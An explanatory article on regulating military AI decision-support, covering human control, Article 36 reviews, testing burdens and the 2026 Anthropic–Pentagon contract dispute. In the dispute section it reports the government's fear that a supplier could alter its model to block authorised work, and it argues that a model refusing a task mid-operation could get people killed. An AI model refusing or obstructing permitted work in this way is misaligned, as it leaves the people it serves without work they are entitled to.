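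In a 2021 position paper for the UN conference on conventional weapons, China said that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that people must be able to halt them at any time. The paper isn't binding. The ability to halt a system is also a better safeguard for weapons than for AI that advises officers, because an officer can already ignore a recommendation but needs a way to tell when he should.

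States may yet agree on something stronger for autonomous weapons. Britain has joined a UN consensus on preparing an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to them, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. The states still have to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, but even that might not cover software that only advises.

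### Should decision support have the same rules as autonomous weapons?

Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision-support software to see whether one set of rules could cover both. An autonomous weapon operates during the attack, whereas decision-support software can affect the earlier choice of targets and the later assessment of damage. A mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill directly, while a mistake by the software causes harm only if someone acts on it. According to War on the Rocks, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine.

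The remedies therefore differ for autonomous weapons and decision-support software. Commanders can limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area of operation and mission length, and keep a way to switch it off. For decision-support software, Blanchard and Bruun emphasise users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard its output.

The same equipment can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires without an operator's decision. Decision support can also become an autonomous weapon in practice if operators approve everything it recommends.

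Blanchard and Bruun would therefore consider not only the software but also its surroundings, its connections to weapons, and who must authorise its use. Suppose one program prints the depot's coordinates for a planner, and another sends them to a gun that can be fired with a single click. The programs may be equally accurate, but the planner has more chances to notice a mistake, which a test of accuracy alone would not show.

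Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful, might already apply to decision-support tools. Blanchard and Bruun say it clearly covers autonomous weapons, but that its application to decision support is less certain. The ICRC argues that it covers both software built into weapon platforms and software that influences how forces use weapons. If states accepted this reading, the treaty's parties would have a binding duty to review tools such as Asgard. That would be an improvement, although a review before a system enters service can't determine whether a later attack on a particular depot is proportionate.

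Blanchard and Bruun write that states could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no special approach. They recommend considering whether a dedicated process is needed, but leave the choice to states. Combined talks could reuse years of work on accountability and human control, but they would need new rules for AI advice, because limits on where a weapon may fly don't help an officer recognise a bad estimate.

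### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government disputed whether a supplier may set limits on how the military uses its AI. Anthropic had excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from the uses of Claude allowed under its Pentagon contracts.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why the company he runs would not remove the exclusions. His case against autonomous weapons was partly about context. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, though the weapons may prove critical to national defence. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he named operational planning as one of Claude's existing uses.

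Both exclusions would have allowed Claude to produce all three lines about the depot, because a person would still have decided whether to attack. The boundary in dispute was therefore narrower than the ICRC's.

Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports the Pentagon's position that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that vendors should not dictate how. A good argument for this is that the public can hold a government to account for a war but has much less control over a software company. A model that refused a task during an operation could also get people killed. A restriction written into the contract is less dangerous than such a refusal, because the armed forces know about it in advance and can buy another model for that task.

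After the negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The government used two different laws to do so, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. The results so far conflict:

- **California:** On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.
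- **Washington, DC:** On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

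Seventeen former national security officials then warned that the September ruling could discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse expected the court to grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

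The cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither will settle what military AI should be allowed to do. Even the August ruling lets the Pentagon switch providers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. A supplier's restrictions apply only to its own products, and the Pentagon says it has already moved Maven to other models.

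### What must the person do?

Reserving a decision for people means little unless someone defines what they have to do. Suppose an AI system rates a strike on a shell depot near houses as proportionate. One colonel reads the rating and clicks "approve". Another asks what the depot contains, calls the analyst who watched the houses, and writes down why destroying the shells justifies the expected harm to civilians. Both colonels have formally decided, and neither the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor the British "context-appropriate human involvement" clearly rules out what the first one did.

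The ICRC would call the first colonel a rubber stamp. It says users must be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs, check them against another source, and have enough time to deliberate. It notes that a US Army handbook treats slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. It also warns that a system may combine several steps that people used to do separately, leaving the officer able only to approve or reject the whole plan.

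An armed force could order the colonel to postpone the attack if he can't meet these conditions. Inspectors could then look for missing checks. But the order would need an exception for sudden attacks, and commanders might claim it whenever they wanted to move faster.

### What would a ban on recommendations cost?

A ban on recommendations would prevent the first colonel's shortcut, but it would also remove the second colonel's best help. Suppose planners could attack the depot with any of six combinations of bomb and fuze, at any of 24 hours and at any of five aim points, giving 720 options. Most would kill about three civilians, but a single option would be just as effective and would be expected to kill only one. A planner with time to examine 20 options at random would have less than a 3 per cent chance of finding it (20 ÷ 720), while a program could recommend it immediately.

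The ban would also be easy to get round. If the software may display all 720 estimates, the planner can sort them by expected deaths and find the same option at the top. The one useful difference is that he has chosen what to sort by, whereas a recommendation can hide that choice, as the weight *w* did in the convoy example.

A narrower rule could allow recommendations about how to attack a target that people have already identified and verified, but restrict recommendations about which new targets to attack. Software could still recommend the safer bomb and midnight timing, but the rule would limit software that generates long lists of people and buildings. The rule wouldn't always reduce harm. A commander who would have cancelled an attack with three expected deaths may go ahead if a recommendation lowers the number to one. That attack may be lawful, but the recommendation would have raised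 the expected deaths from zero to one.

### How much testing is enough?

Drawing the line by context avoids these problems of definition, but enforcing it can require a lot of testing. Suppose a force wants to be 95 per cent confident that a program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 occupied buildings. It would need about 3,000 independent tests without a miss, because a program that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would still pass 3,000 tests in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The tests would have to use buildings like those in the next war, and the force might have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

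Testing AI is practical for image recognition if engineers have enough pictures with known answers, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. It is much harder for casualty estimates, which investigators have to check on the ground.
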